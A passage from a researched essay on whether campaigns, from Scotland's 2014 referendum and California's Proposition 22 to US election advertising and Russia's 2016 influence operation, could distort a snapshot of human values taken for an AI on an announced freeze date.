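The effect of Brexit is harder to separate from that of the campaign. In June 2016 the UK voted to leave the EU, although 62 per cent of Scottish voters chose to stay. Curtice compared people who wanted the UK to leave the EU or the EU's powers to be reduced with people who wanted those powers kept or strengthened. Between 2015 and 2023, support for independence fell from 41 to 31 per cent in the first group and rose from 39 to 67 per cent in the second. Much of the rise in support since 2015 therefore seems to depend on Brexit, which changed what independence would mean.

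The 2015 survey, the only one between the two referendums, is good evidence that the campaign's effect lasted for about a year. The later figures are weaker evidence because they combine whatever remained of that effect with a reaction to Brexit. Henderson and colleagues find that the 2014 referendum influenced how Scots vote far more than the 2016 one did, but that finding is about voting behaviour in general, not the level of support for independence.

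### Was it simply democracy?

Many people would object to treating such a campaign as a danger. Two sides argued openly for two years, and the public listened and then decided. If an announced freeze date led to a similar worldwide debate about human values, that might be better preparation for the snapshot than no campaign.

Turnout in Scotland's 2014 independence referendum was 84.6 per cent, and Mitchell's *Why Was That the Outcome?* attributes part of this to the length of the campaign and the engagement it allowed. Henderson and Mitchell found that about half of Yes voters and a quarter of No voters said the campaign had made them more involved in politics. In Ipsos' *Meet the switchers*, some voters said independence had become more attractive the more they researched the arguments on both sides. Ten years after the vote, 52 per cent of Scots in a YouGov survey were glad the referendum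 had taken place and 33 per cent thought it had been a bad idea.

The evidence that people learned much is weaker. In the 2014 Scottish Social Attitudes survey, only 37 per cent of men and 27 per cent of women felt sure what independence would bring. In the Scottish Referendum Study, 28 per cent of No voters gave "too many unanswered questions" as their main reason. These doubts may have been sensible, given the real uncertainty, but people still voted without having settled many of the facts.

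Campaigners choose and time their arguments to win votes by polling day, and money affects which arguments people hear most often. The Vow, a promise of extra powers for Scotland, was timed strategically, although it seems to have achieved little, since only about 3 per cent of No voters gave that promise as their main reason. Democracies tolerate this kind of campaigning partly because voters can think again once the campaign is over.

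A value freeze would remove the opportunity to reconsider. In 2014 the No side argued that staying in the UK was the safest way for Scotland to stay in the EU, and within two years the UK had voted to leave. Few people seem to have based their vote on this question, but anyone who did had good reason to reconsider. An AI with values fixed on 18 September 2014 would have kept acting on a preference based on a failed prediction, unless its extrapolation corrected the mistake.

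A Yes victory would have been very difficult to undo, but that alone does not make a campaign illegitimate. An independent Scotland could still have changed its government and laws, and perhaps sought to rejoin the UK. A value freeze, however, settles the standard by which an AI judges all later decisions, so persuading people even temporarily could affect questions that nobody had discussed during the campaign.

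### Would people endorse how they were persuaded?

One possible way to tell legitimate persuasion from manipulation is to test whether people still endorse their new view once they know how they came to hold it. Researchers could tell them who paid for the arguments they heard, why those arguments appeared when they did and how the other side would have answered, then ask for their view again after some time. The campaign would look more like persuasion if people kept their new view and more like manipulation if they dropped it.

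Scotland would probably do fairly well on the test, since the campaigners were mostly open about who they were and what they wanted. Ten years later, 70 per cent of Yes voters would still vote the same way, which is also encouraging. But the test requires first explaining to voters how the campaign had worked on them, and nobody had done that here.

The test has weaknesses. People might be grateful for very effective indoctrination, so researchers should also ask before a campaign which methods of persuasion people would accept. The explanation could become propaganda if a rival wrote it. People might also abandon a sound argument because they disliked whoever had paid to promote it, so they would need to hear the case for and against the view as well as the history of the campaign.

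People also need time to find out how a campaign was run. Scots have had years to do so, but under a strict value freeze, anything people learned about a campaign after the freeze date would come too late to change the frozen values.

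## California's Proposition 22: firms campaigning before a vote that was hard to undo

In Scotland, two broad movements argued for two years over a question most voters cared about. A pre-freeze campaign might look quite different if the main campaigners were companies protecting their income. Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies paid for most of the campaign for Proposition 22, which Californians voted on in November 2020. The law made the companies' drivers independent contractors instead of employees and left the state's lawmakers little power to change it later.

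### What the companies spent, and what they stood to gain

In September 2019 California's governor signed Assembly Bill 5, which narrowed the range of jobs that companies could give to contractors. Companies owe employees benefits such as paid sick leave, so the law threatened to make drivers much more expensive. The Los Angeles Times recounts in *Billions have been spent on California's ballot measure battles* that Uber and Lyft pledged to fight back with a ballot measure that would keep drivers as contractors and give them limited benefits. DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates joined them.

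After losing in the legislature, the companies used the next general election to reverse the result, so they were not reacting to a date that someone else had announced. The case is a good test of how much firms will spend when a public vote is about to bind them for years, but it is weak evidence on whether a date alone provokes a campaign.

The measure was the most expensive in the state's history. Supporters raised $202.9 million and opponents $19.7 million, according to Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors* (2020). The opposition came mainly from labour unions. By mid-October, five companies had supplied more than 90 per cent of the two sides' combined money, the Los Angeles Times reported in *In Prop. 22, app-based companies ask voters* (2020).

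The day after the vote, Uber's shares rose by more than 13 per cent and Lyft's by 12 per cent. Common Dreams (2020) quotes the journalist Hamilton Nolan, who put the companies' gain at around $8 billion after they spent around $200 million. Some of the rise may have been a reaction to the presidential election on the same day. But if the measure was worth $8 billion to the companies, spending $200 million was worthwhile if it raised their chance of winning by at least 2.5 percentage points. The threshold was probably lower, because share prices before the vote already reflected some chance of a win. So a company can have reason to spend heavily on advertising even if it doesn't think advertising works well. The benefits of winning before a value freeze could last much longer, so an even smaller increase in the chance of winning would justify the same spending.

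The companies also had a way to reach voters that their opponents lacked. They used their own apps to tell drivers and customers how to vote, according to The Bold Italic, a San Francisco magazine. Before picking up a ride, Uber drivers had to tap either "Yes on Prop 22" or "OK" in response to campaign messages.

A driver who opposed the measure had no button for saying so. If an AI learned people's values from a log of those taps, without knowing which options the screen offered, it might count him as a supporter. Records of behaviour are supposed to protect a snapshot from false answers in surveys, but companies that run popular apps produce many of those records and decide which choices the apps offer.

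### The result, and how hard it was to change

Proposition 22 passed by about 58 per cent to 42. It gave drivers some help with health insurance, but Capital & Main, a California news site, points out that only "engaged" time counted towards the 25 hours a week they needed to qualify. The measure also cancelled local laws that had protected drivers during the pandemic.

Most amendments to the measure would need the votes of seven-eighths of the legislature, so just over an eighth of its members could block one. Capital & Main notes that the same threshold would apply to any law allowing drivers to bargain collectively. The companies needed a majority in only one election. If voters later changed their minds, the law would stay in force unless someone paid for a repeal campaign and won another election.

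The other way to undo Proposition 22 was through the courts. In January 2021 a large union and four drivers sued to have the measure declared unconstitutional (Ballotpedia, *California App Based Drivers Regulations Initiative (2020)*). They won in the trial court. In March 2023 the Court of Appeal restored most of the measure but removed its definition of an "amendment", which the judges thought took too much power from the legislature (California Workplace Law Blog, *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22 as Constitutional*, 2024).

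In *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024), the California Supreme Court then ruled for the companies on the main question. The drivers had argued that the state constitution gives the legislature power over compensation for injured workers, so voters could not exclude drivers from that compensation. The judges unanimously held that voters share this power. They were not asked whether other parts of the measure restrict the legislature too much, and they did not decide that question. Nearly four years after the vote, drivers were still contractors, and it was still unclear how far a ballot measure can limit what lawmakers do later.

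### What campaign money buys

The side with ten times as much money won, but it might have won without the extra money. Nobody ran an experiment on Proposition 22, so the closest evidence comes from Oregon, where Rogers and Middleton (2012), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups*, studied a real campaign on 12 state measures in the 2008 election.

A political group called Defend Oregon planned to mail voting guides to most Oregon households. The group supported four measures and opposed eight. The researchers chose 700 small and medium-sized voting precincts, with about 321,000 registered voters, and randomly assigned 500 to get the guides as planned and 200 to get none. The guides came in several versions, including one about government waste and taxes for households that a commercial model classed as conservative, and one that looked even-handed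 for moderates.

Rogers and Middleton then compared the official results. On 10 of the 12 measures, the guides moved the margin between yes and no by 2.5 to 6 percentage points in the direction the group wanted. One person who switches from yes to no changes the margin by two votes, so a five-point shift means about 2.5 voters in every 100 switched. Turnout didn't change, and neither did the share of voters who skipped the measures, apart from a small effect on one measure. The guides apparently persuaded people who would have voted on the measures anyway.

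The guides had an estimated effect of five or six points on each of two measures that lost by less. One, on minimum prison sentences, lost by about two points, and the other, on using public resources to collect political funds, lost by one. Both would probably have passed without the guides. This conclusion assumes that the guides worked equally well in the large precincts outside the experiment, but Rogers and Middleton found no link between precinct size and the effect among the precincts in the experiment.

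Persuasion was also cheap, at what Rogers and Middleton estimate was $1.84 for each vote added to the margin on each measure. Another Oregon mailing that year, which corrected a false belief about a senator's position on abortion, cost about $40 per vote. Rogers and Middleton suggest that a short, factual-looking guide is especially useful to voters facing a long list of measures. Oregonians vote by post, so some may have filled in their ballots with the guide beside them.

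The experiment measured votes, so it doesn't show whether people's convictions changed. A voter who copies a recommendation onto a ballot is making a real choice, so they aren't misreporting, but they may have no belief about the matter before or after voting.

Older studies without random assignment disagree about whether campaign spending affects the vote on ballot measures. Rogers and Middleton cite Elisabeth Gerber, who found that spending by business-type groups has no effect on whether a measure passes, and Bowler and Donovan, who thought that supporters mostly waste their money but opponents do not. Thomas Stratmann used data on television advertising across several Californian media markets and found that spending helps both sides.

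A simple comparison of spending and results can mislead, because campaigners decide how much to spend partly based on their chances of winning. Suppose a popular measure wins by 40 points and its supporters spend nothing, while supporters of an unpopular measure spend $50 million and lose by two points. Spending would seem to lose votes, even if the second measure would have lost by 20 points without it. Two of the Oregon measures resembled the popular one and passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote and almost no campaigning. The comparison can also overstate the effect of spending when donors prefer to back a side that is already winning. Random assignment avoids both problems.

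None of this shows whether Proposition 22 would have passed without the companies' campaign. Its 16-point margin was much larger than any effect in Oregon, but the companies could afford far more than one or two pieces of mail per household.

### Data centres in November 2026

In November 2026 American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI depends on, and sided against data centres in 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

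Many of the results were lopsided. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* reports that about 80 per cent of voters in Wilmington voted against rezoning land for data centres. Voters in Piqua banned data centres by two to one, and removed the mayor and two other commissioners who had approved one for Meta.

As with Proposition 22, the people who wanted a decision on data centres often put it to a vote themselves. In April, only five local measures were certain for the year, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) found that more than half of the measures on the November ballot began as citizens' initiatives. Some opponents also sought a result that would be hard to reverse. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in the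 city's charter, and the group Conserve Ohio wants to add one on large data centres to the state constitution in 2027.

It is unclear how much the industry spent on these local votes. Build American AI, a group funded by technology investors, began a campaign in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas around the end of August. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the campaign's cost in the millions of dollars, but the group did not disclose the amount.

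Much more money went into attacks on data centres. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general election advertisements about them, almost all negative, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). AdImpact, the firm that tracked the spending, could not identify any advertisement that openly made a positive case, so its figures may not cover Build American AI's campaign. The total is for the midterm elections generally, and doesn't show how much was spent reaching voters in the towns with local measures.

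Much of the public's turn against data centres came before the negative advertising. In June, Monterey Park in California was on course to ban them with 86 per cent support, according to E&E News' *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*. Wilkins cites a national survey in August in which 61 per cent of adults opposed new data centres near their homes, 12 points more than in March. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) counted only about $45 million of advertising on the subject in the main races by the end of August. Candidates of both parties seem to have spent money on an issue that already angered voters, though the advertising may have added to the anger.

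Reporters and organisers give fairly concrete reasons for the industry's defeat. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on doors. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organiser in Texas said rural voters resented large tax breaks for data centres when officials said there was no money for schools. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said more broadly in NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) that people feel they have lost control over AI, and that some fear for their jobs or for humanity's survival. None of these explanations has been properly tested.

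The data-centre votes suggest that late advertising is unlikely to change views that people have formed from their own bills and neighbourhoods. In 2020, few Californians had similar experience of the legal status of drivers, which may have made them easier to persuade. That would fit the evidence from Oregon. However, the companies behind Proposition 22 also had ten times their opponents' money, while most advertising about data centres opposed them, so it is unclear from these two cases how much of the difference came from familiarity and how much from money.

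### A favourable vote or a change in values

Uber and Lyft wanted Californians to vote yes on one measure, and they didn't need to make voters care less about workers. Their advertisements appealed to a value many people already held, drivers' freedom to choose when and where they work. Someone could vote yes out of concern for drivers, a wish for cheap rides or a misunderstanding of the measure.

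As in Scotland, the campaign would affect a snapshot of opinions on specific questions, but it would probably change little in a record of general values, such as how much people care about fairness at work. An AI that used the votes as evidence of those values could still misjudge them, for instance by concluding from the 58 per cent that most Californians think sick pay is unimportant.

Companies would therefore have most reason to campaign before a freeze if the snapshot recorded specific opinions. The Oregon guides show that votes on specific questions can be cheap to change, while no ballot-measure study estimates what it costs to change a value. Companies also have less reason to pay to change values. Five firms could share the cost of the Proposition 22 campaign because they would receive most of the benefit, but if the public came to care less about workers' rights, every employer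 would gain, including those that had paid nothing.

But recording general values would not remove the problem when a technology is too new for people to have settled values about it. A company selling such a technology would be campaigning among people with even less experience with it than Californians had with drivers' contracts.

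## American election advertising: how persuasion fades and why timing matters

Nobody knows how many votes the companies' campaign won for Proposition 22, or how long those voters stayed persuaded. Researchers know more about campaigns for American candidates, because some campaigns have let them randomly choose who sees an advertisement or gets a visit. Most of the effects they found were small and faded within days or weeks, but even effects that brief could last long enough for a pre-freeze campaign.

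### Three weeks of television in Texas

During Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign in January 2006, researchers decided at random when his advertisements would start in different parts of the state. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, describe this as the first large-scale experiment on paid political advertising. It used about $2 million of television and radio time.

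*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, explains the design. The campaign covered 20 media markets, areas that receive the same local television stations. In 18 of them, the week the television advertisements started and the amount of airtime they got were chosen at random. Interviewers phoned about 1,000 registered voters a day and asked about their preferences without mentioning the advertisements. They did another round of interviews about a month after the campaign ended, shortly before the March primary.

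The main advertisement contained very little argument. It showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry said he was proud of Texas. Even so, it improved his standing by an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks it aired, and by about 6 points at the highest volume of advertising. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. The radio advertisements had no significant effect at any time.

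At the highest volume, television advertising cost about $3 million a week. J-PAL puts this at less than $5 for each person persuaded, since five per cent of an electorate of 14 million is 700,000 people. The January advertisements were still poor value because their effect had disappeared by the March primary. Running them in the week before a vote would have been excellent value, if they had worked equally well then.

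Gerber and colleagues think the advertisements worked by priming, which means bringing certain thoughts to mind so that, for a while, people judge a candidate by them. A Texan who saw the landscapes on Tuesday evening and told an interviewer on Wednesday that she supported Perry meant it, but she might have answered differently a week later.

### How fast the effect fades

The Texas experiment shows that the effect disappeared within a week, but not how much of it disappeared each day. Hill, Lo and colleagues estimated the daily rate in *How Quickly We Forget* (2013), using survey interviews with about 12,000 people in the two months before the 2000 presidential election and 3,002 people in the weeks before the 2006 elections for governor, Senate and House of Representatives. For each person, they calculated how many advertisements for each side had run locally on the day of the interview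 and on each of the previous 42 days.

In the presidential race, seeing an advertisement on the day of the interview had 38 times as much impact as seeing one during the previous six weeks. Campaigns choose where to advertise, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment. But the advertisements had no apparent effect on the 7 per cent of people who never watched television news and probably watched little television. This makes it less likely that other local campaign activity explains the result.

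Hill and colleagues estimated that the half-life of an advertising effect, the time it takes to shrink by half, was about four days in the presidential race and one to two days in the others. The presidential figure is uncertain, because estimates ranged from 2 to 11 days depending on the curve used. The curves that fitted best fell steeply for a few days and then levelled off, leaving a small effect even after six weeks. In the other races no effect seemed to remain after about five days, though few of those candidates had advertised early enough to give a good test.

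These short-lived preferences also affected how people voted. In the 2000 county results, advertisements shown on the day before the election had about 28 times as much impact per viewing as those shown over the previous six weeks.

Hill and colleagues conclude that votes in the lower-level races can be "rented" but not bought. They give the example of Meg Whitman, who ran for governor of California in 2010 and spent $140 million to her opponent's $25 million. She spent most of her money on summer advertising, which kept her ahead until mid-September. Her opponent then began spending, and she lost by a clear margin.

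### Why some persuasion lasts longer

These half-lives are hard to reconcile with Scotland, where the rise in support for independence persisted more than a year after the referendum. How much thought people gave the question may partly explain the difference. Hill and colleagues argue that most people pay little attention to political messages and, when asked for an opinion, form one from whatever they happen to remember. A minority weigh each message as they hear it and store the resulting opinion, which can outlast their memory of the message. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment by Chong and Druckman in which the effects of strong arguments about urban growth had mostly worn off 21 days later, except among people who scored very high on a test of their inclination to think hard.

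Newspaper opinion articles demand more thought than television advertisements, and their effects seem to last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested five of them in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. Readers' views on the issue moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month.

Repetition may also help persuasion last. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) observe in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and commentators generally accept that the effect of one exposure to partisan media may fade quickly, and that the effects of many exposures add up. If both are true, a broadcaster that repeats a message for years could maintain a shift in opinion even though the effect of each broadcast soon fades. *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election* reports a large field experiment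 in the 2014 race for governor of Texas, in which a campaign that combined several kinds of outreach had some durable effects on attitudes to the candidate.

The Scottish campaign repeated its messages for two years, on a question that many people thought about seriously. A pre-freeze campaign might resemble it if the public took the freeze seriously, or the Perry advertisements if it did not. Either kind could affect the snapshot, but advertisements like Perry's would have to run much closer to the freeze date.

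### What a half-life means for a freeze date

Suppose a campaign moves opinion by *e* points, *d* days before the freeze date, and the effect has a half-life of *h* days. The effect that remains on the freeze date is:

e × 2^(−d/h)

An effect of 4 points with a half-life of 14 days shrinks to a sixteenth, or 0.25 points, if the campaign runs 56 days (four half-lives) early. If the campaign runs one day early, about 3.8 points remain. These numbers are only illustrative, and the 14-day half-life is longer than any of the estimates for television advertising. The table also shows a half-life of four days, close to the estimate for the 2000 presidential race.

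| Days before the freeze date | Points left, 14-day half-life | Points left, 4-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.25 | less than 0.01 |
| 28 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 14 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

If persuasion has a shorter half-life, early campaigning has almost no lasting effect, but a campaign on the last day loses little of its effect. Fast fading is therefore a reason to campaign late rather than not at all.

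The formula assumes that the whole effect fades. If a tenth of it were permanent and the rest had a 14-day half-life, a campaign 56 days early would leave about 0.6 points instead of 0.25. Early campaigning would then have some value, especially for an organisation that could keep it up for years.

Elections are also vulnerable to last-minute persuasion, but they are repeated. In 2006 Deborah Pryce, a Republican congresswoman from Ohio, had a large advertising lead in the final week. Hill and colleagues estimate that this lead gained her about 2.2 points, and she won by less than one point. If those advertisements decided the race, voters who had since changed their minds could vote differently two years later.

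In the example where a campaign's effect halves every 14 days, a campaign on the day before the freeze adds 3.8 points to the snapshot. Eight weeks later, only about 0.2 points of that effect remain among the public, but the AI still acts on the full 3.8.

Similar errors could occur without any campaign. Hill and colleagues cite a study by Healy, Malhotra and Mo, who found that a college football team's win on the weekend before an election raised the incumbent's vote share by about one percentage point, while earlier wins had no effect. A snapshot of values on a single day would make moods like this permanent too.

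The harm from a shift of a few points would depend on how the AI uses the snapshot. An AI that follows the majority would be affected only on questions where opinion is almost evenly divided, while one that weighs each view by the number of people who hold it would be affected a little on every question.

### Saving money for the end

Acharya, Grillo and colleagues (2024) show in *Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests* that average television spending rose towards election day in competitive races for governor, Senate and House between 2000 and 2014. They explain this with a model in which two candidates with fixed budgets decide how much to spend in each period. Candidates have a reason to spread their money out, because each extra dollar spent in a period has less effect than the one before. But leads in popularity decay, so it also helps to save money for later. If leads did not decay,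 both candidates would spend the same amount in every period. The faster leads decay, the more steeply both increase their spending.

If each doubling of a day's spending adds the same amount of support, and the half-life is again 14 days, the best plan is to double the rate of spending every 14 days. An eight-week campaign would then spend just over half its budget in the last two weeks and about 7 per cent in the first two.

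Campaigners before a value freeze would have less reason than candidates to hold back resources, because there would be no later contest over the same values. Candidates may want to save money for future elections, and in one version of the model by Acharya and colleagues, both candidates spend less once one is far ahead.

The way the snapshot is taken would also affect when campaigns spend. In the model, early voting leads candidates to spend more early in the race, because some people vote before election day. A snapshot collected over several months, or taken on a date drawn at random from a known period, would probably have a similar effect.

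Real campaigners may not time their spending so precisely. When Acharya and colleagues used spending patterns to infer how fast candidates thought their leads decayed, their estimates varied widely between races. Neither the type of office nor the availability of early voting explained the variation.

### Near-zero effects in general elections

The worked example assumes that a campaign can move opinion by 4 points. In American general elections, where voters choose between the parties' nominees, most campaign contact seems to achieve far less. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments and added nine new studies. In the existing experiments, contact within two months of a general election moved the vote by an average of 0.13 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55.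 That is about one vote for every 800 people contacted. Most of the contact was by mail, by phone or at the door.

They ran their own studies with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. In the randomised ones, Working America first recruited voters to an online survey on many topics. Canvassers then visited them with either a political or a placebo message, and the voters later answered more surveys. Adding the new studies brought the average effect of personal contact near a general election to 0.58 points, which was still not clearly different from zero.

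Four of the studies measured the effects of early contact twice, and three of these also tested late contact. The table gives the effects in percentage points, as Kalla and Broockman calculated them. Their figure for Texas differs slightly from J-PAL's.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
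| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the effects in the first column of figures are statistically distinguishable from zero. The decay model correctly predicts that early contact worked and then wore off, but it does not explain why late contact failed even at first. In these elections the effect *e* seems to have shrunk as the vote approached, so campaigners could not have solved the problem of fading by waiting.

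Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, also found little persuasion during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed a new sample of Americans one or two current campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement as a placebo. They ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions was not statistically significant. Attacks worked about as well as positive messages, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly.

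These results differ from those of Hill and colleagues, who found that advertising could decide a close race, mostly because the studies measured different amounts of advertising. Coppock and colleagues tested one extra advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. Hill's team calculated the effect of people seeing one candidate's advertisements twice a day for six weeks and the opponent's once a day. In a presidential race, this gained the candidate 2.9 points by election day, or about 0.07 points for each of the 42 extra viewings. An effect that small would fall well within the margin of error of Kalla and Broockman's average. They accept that many such effects might add up, and that there were few good experiments on television.

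Later evidence from randomised advertising also points to small effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times in total and found that they made little difference to the Democratic vote share in the precincts concerned.

### Firm views and party labels

Kalla and Broockman attribute the near-zero effects mainly to what voters already know. By the last weeks of a general election, one more leaflet adds little because people have heard most of the arguments they care about from the news and can see each candidate's party on the ballot.

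Their explanation draws on Andrew Gelman and Gary King, who asked in 1993 why polls swing so much during American presidential campaigns when the results are so predictable. On this account, voters' choices come to match their existing political leanings as the election approaches. A summer poll reaches many people before this has happened, so a speech or a scandal can temporarily change their answers. These swings are large but of little use in predicting how people will eventually vote.

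The best argument for announcing a freeze date is that a long public debate might bring people's stated opinions closer to their settled leanings, if they have such leanings and hear from both sides. A snapshot taken at the end of the debate could then be more accurate than one taken without warning after an unusual week of news.

The argument is weaker where people have no party label to guide them. In experiments on ballot measures, Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 points, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 5.0. More than half of these estimates come from the Oregon voting guides, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated estimates would. In primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, the average effect was 4.5 points, but this estimate is very uncertain.

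One of the North Carolina experiments shows the contrast within a single campaign. Canvassers talked to voters about the candidates for president and senator, with no detectable effect on either race. They also left a leaflet about other races, including a state supreme court race where the ballot did not show the candidates' parties. Support for the endorsed judge rose by roughly nine points. Some people may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey, so the effect on actual votes could have been smaller.

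A snapshot of human values would probably include both kinds of question. Most adults already have a view on abortion or the existence of God, and a month of advertising probably wouldn't change it. Few have a settled view on whether a computer program can suffer, or on how much an AI should sacrifice for people who will live in 10,000 years. On those questions, campaigners might do at least as well as they do on ballot measures, unless parties and churches took positions early enough to guide their followers.

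### When opposing campaigns do not cancel out

Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other out, which limits how far a whole election moves. Hill and colleagues note that advertising is heaviest in the closest races, where most of it offsets the other side's. They estimate that in the last week of the 2000 campaign, the average household in the contested states saw about 25 advertisements a day for George W. Bush and 20 for Al Gore. This lead gained Bush only about 0.6 points, although that may have been enough to decide an extremely close election. Kalla and Broockman point out that cancellation doesn't explain the near-zero effects in the experiments, because an opponent who doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group can't respond to them alone.

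Two campaigns would need similar budgets to cancel out before a freeze, and often they would not have them. The companies behind Proposition 22 had ten times as much money as their opponents. Hill and colleagues advise poorer candidates in lower-level races to save their money for the end. This helps against an opponent who spends too early, as Whitman did, but works less well against one who also waits. In the basic model by Acharya and colleagues, the ratio of the candidates' spending in every period matches that of their initial budgets, so a side with ten times the money still outspends its opponent ten to one in the final week.

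Opposing campaigns with equal budgets do not cancel out if one side gets the timing wrong. With the 14-day half-life, a 4-point campaign two weeks before the freeze leaves 2 points, while an equally persuasive opposing campaign on the last day leaves 3.8. The snapshot moves 1.8 points toward the later side.

Campaigns can also have unequal access to their audience. Uber could show drivers its message before they picked up a ride, and the unions had no comparable channel to buy. A government that controls the national broadcaster has a similar advantage over its critics, and a company whose AI assistant answers people's everyday questions would have one too.

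*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* analyses 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Some advertisements were more persuasive than others by a small but meaningful amount, and common theories of persuasion did little to predict which ones. A campaign that can afford to test its advertisements can therefore spend its money on the most persuasive ones, which adds to the advantage of richer campaigns.

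Coppock and colleagues are more doubtful about the value of tailoring messages, because they found little variation between advertisements. Skill could still matter, since the estimated effects on voting intentions had a standard deviation of about 2 points around the average of 0.7. If that spread is real, an advertisement one standard deviation better than average would gain about 2.7 points, nearly four times the average. But their statistical test could not rule out that all the advertisements were equally effective.

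Future generations would live with the frozen values the longest, but they cannot buy advertising. Neither can animals or any AI systems that turn out to have interests of their own. They would all depend on living people to campaign for them, probably with less money than a company protecting its profits.

Campaigns that cancel out still waste resources. If Bush and Gore had each run half as many advertisements in that final week, the ratio would have been the same and the result probably similar. But neither could safely cut back alone, because the other would have advertised more just before the vote. Before a value freeze, the pressure to match an opponent would be stronger, since the loser could not try again. Both sides would be better off with a spending limit. Some countries impose one in their elections, but no authority could enforce one on every government, company and religious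 movement with an interest in human values.

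## Covert foreign campaigns: the United States in 2016 and Romania in 2024

The campaigners in Scotland, California and Texas were open about what they wanted, and voters could usually find out who was paying. A foreign state trying to change a snapshot of human values would have good reason to hide its involvement. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert attempt by a state or group to sway a public's opinions or behaviour. Russia ran one before the American presidential election of 2016, and researchers later checked whether people who had seen the material changed their minds. In Romania, suspicion of another led the Constitutional Court to annul a presidential election in 2024, which shows one possible response when a vote appears to have been manipulated.

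### The Internet Research Agency and the election date

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was an organisation in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had close ties to Vladimir Putin. In 2019 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* concluded that the IRA, at the Kremlin's direction, had worked to harm Hillary Clinton's chances and help Donald Trump. The IRA's planning went back to at least 2014, when two of its operatives travelled to the United States to gather intelligence.

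The IRA cost about $1.25 million a month to run, but spent only about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements in two years. Most of its output was ordinary posts, which cost nothing to publish. The committee counted over 61,500 posts on Facebook, 116,000 on Instagram and 10.4 million on Twitter.

*The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, by Howard, Ganesh and colleagues, identifies when the IRA was busiest, using data that the social media companies gave the committee. The table gives the paper's monthly averages.

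| Type of activity | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertisements | 207 | 564 | 541 |
| Facebook posts | 360 | 2,442 | 4,234 |
| Instagram posts | 2,110 | 2,611 | 5,956 |
| Tweets | 59,126 | 57,247 | 59,634 |

Some of this activity followed the election calendar. The number of advertisements rose from the party conventions in July 2016 until November, and the busiest day came just after the first debate between Clinton and Trump. Facebook posts jumped after the final debate and again on election day.

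In the six months after the election, the IRA's Instagram posts rose by 238 per cent, its Facebook posts by 59 per cent and its tweets by 52 per cent. Its 95 busiest days on Instagram were all in 2017. These figures cover only the accounts that the companies identified, so they may miss activity at any stage, but they are hard to reconcile with an organisation that cared only about the election.

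According to the Senate committee, the election was one of many opportunities for the IRA. Most of the IRA's material was about race, immigration, gun rights and other subjects that already divided Americans, and was meant to turn them against one another and their government.

The 2016 case therefore supports a weaker version of the claim that states mobilise because of a date. Russia had staff, a budget and hundreds of established accounts before the campaign began, and it increased some of their work around the vote. The first campaigners before a value freeze would probably be similar organisations that already try to change foreign opinion and would need to change only their subject and pace.

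In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A government that wanted the AI to do less could therefore influence the result by stirring up disagreement, without winning anyone over to its own view.

### How many people saw the material

Reach is the number of people who could have seen a message, and persuasion is the change in what they think because of it. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen IRA content over two years, and Twitter counted 288 million views in the eleven weeks around the election. Twitter users liked, shared or replied to the material only about 1.4 million times.

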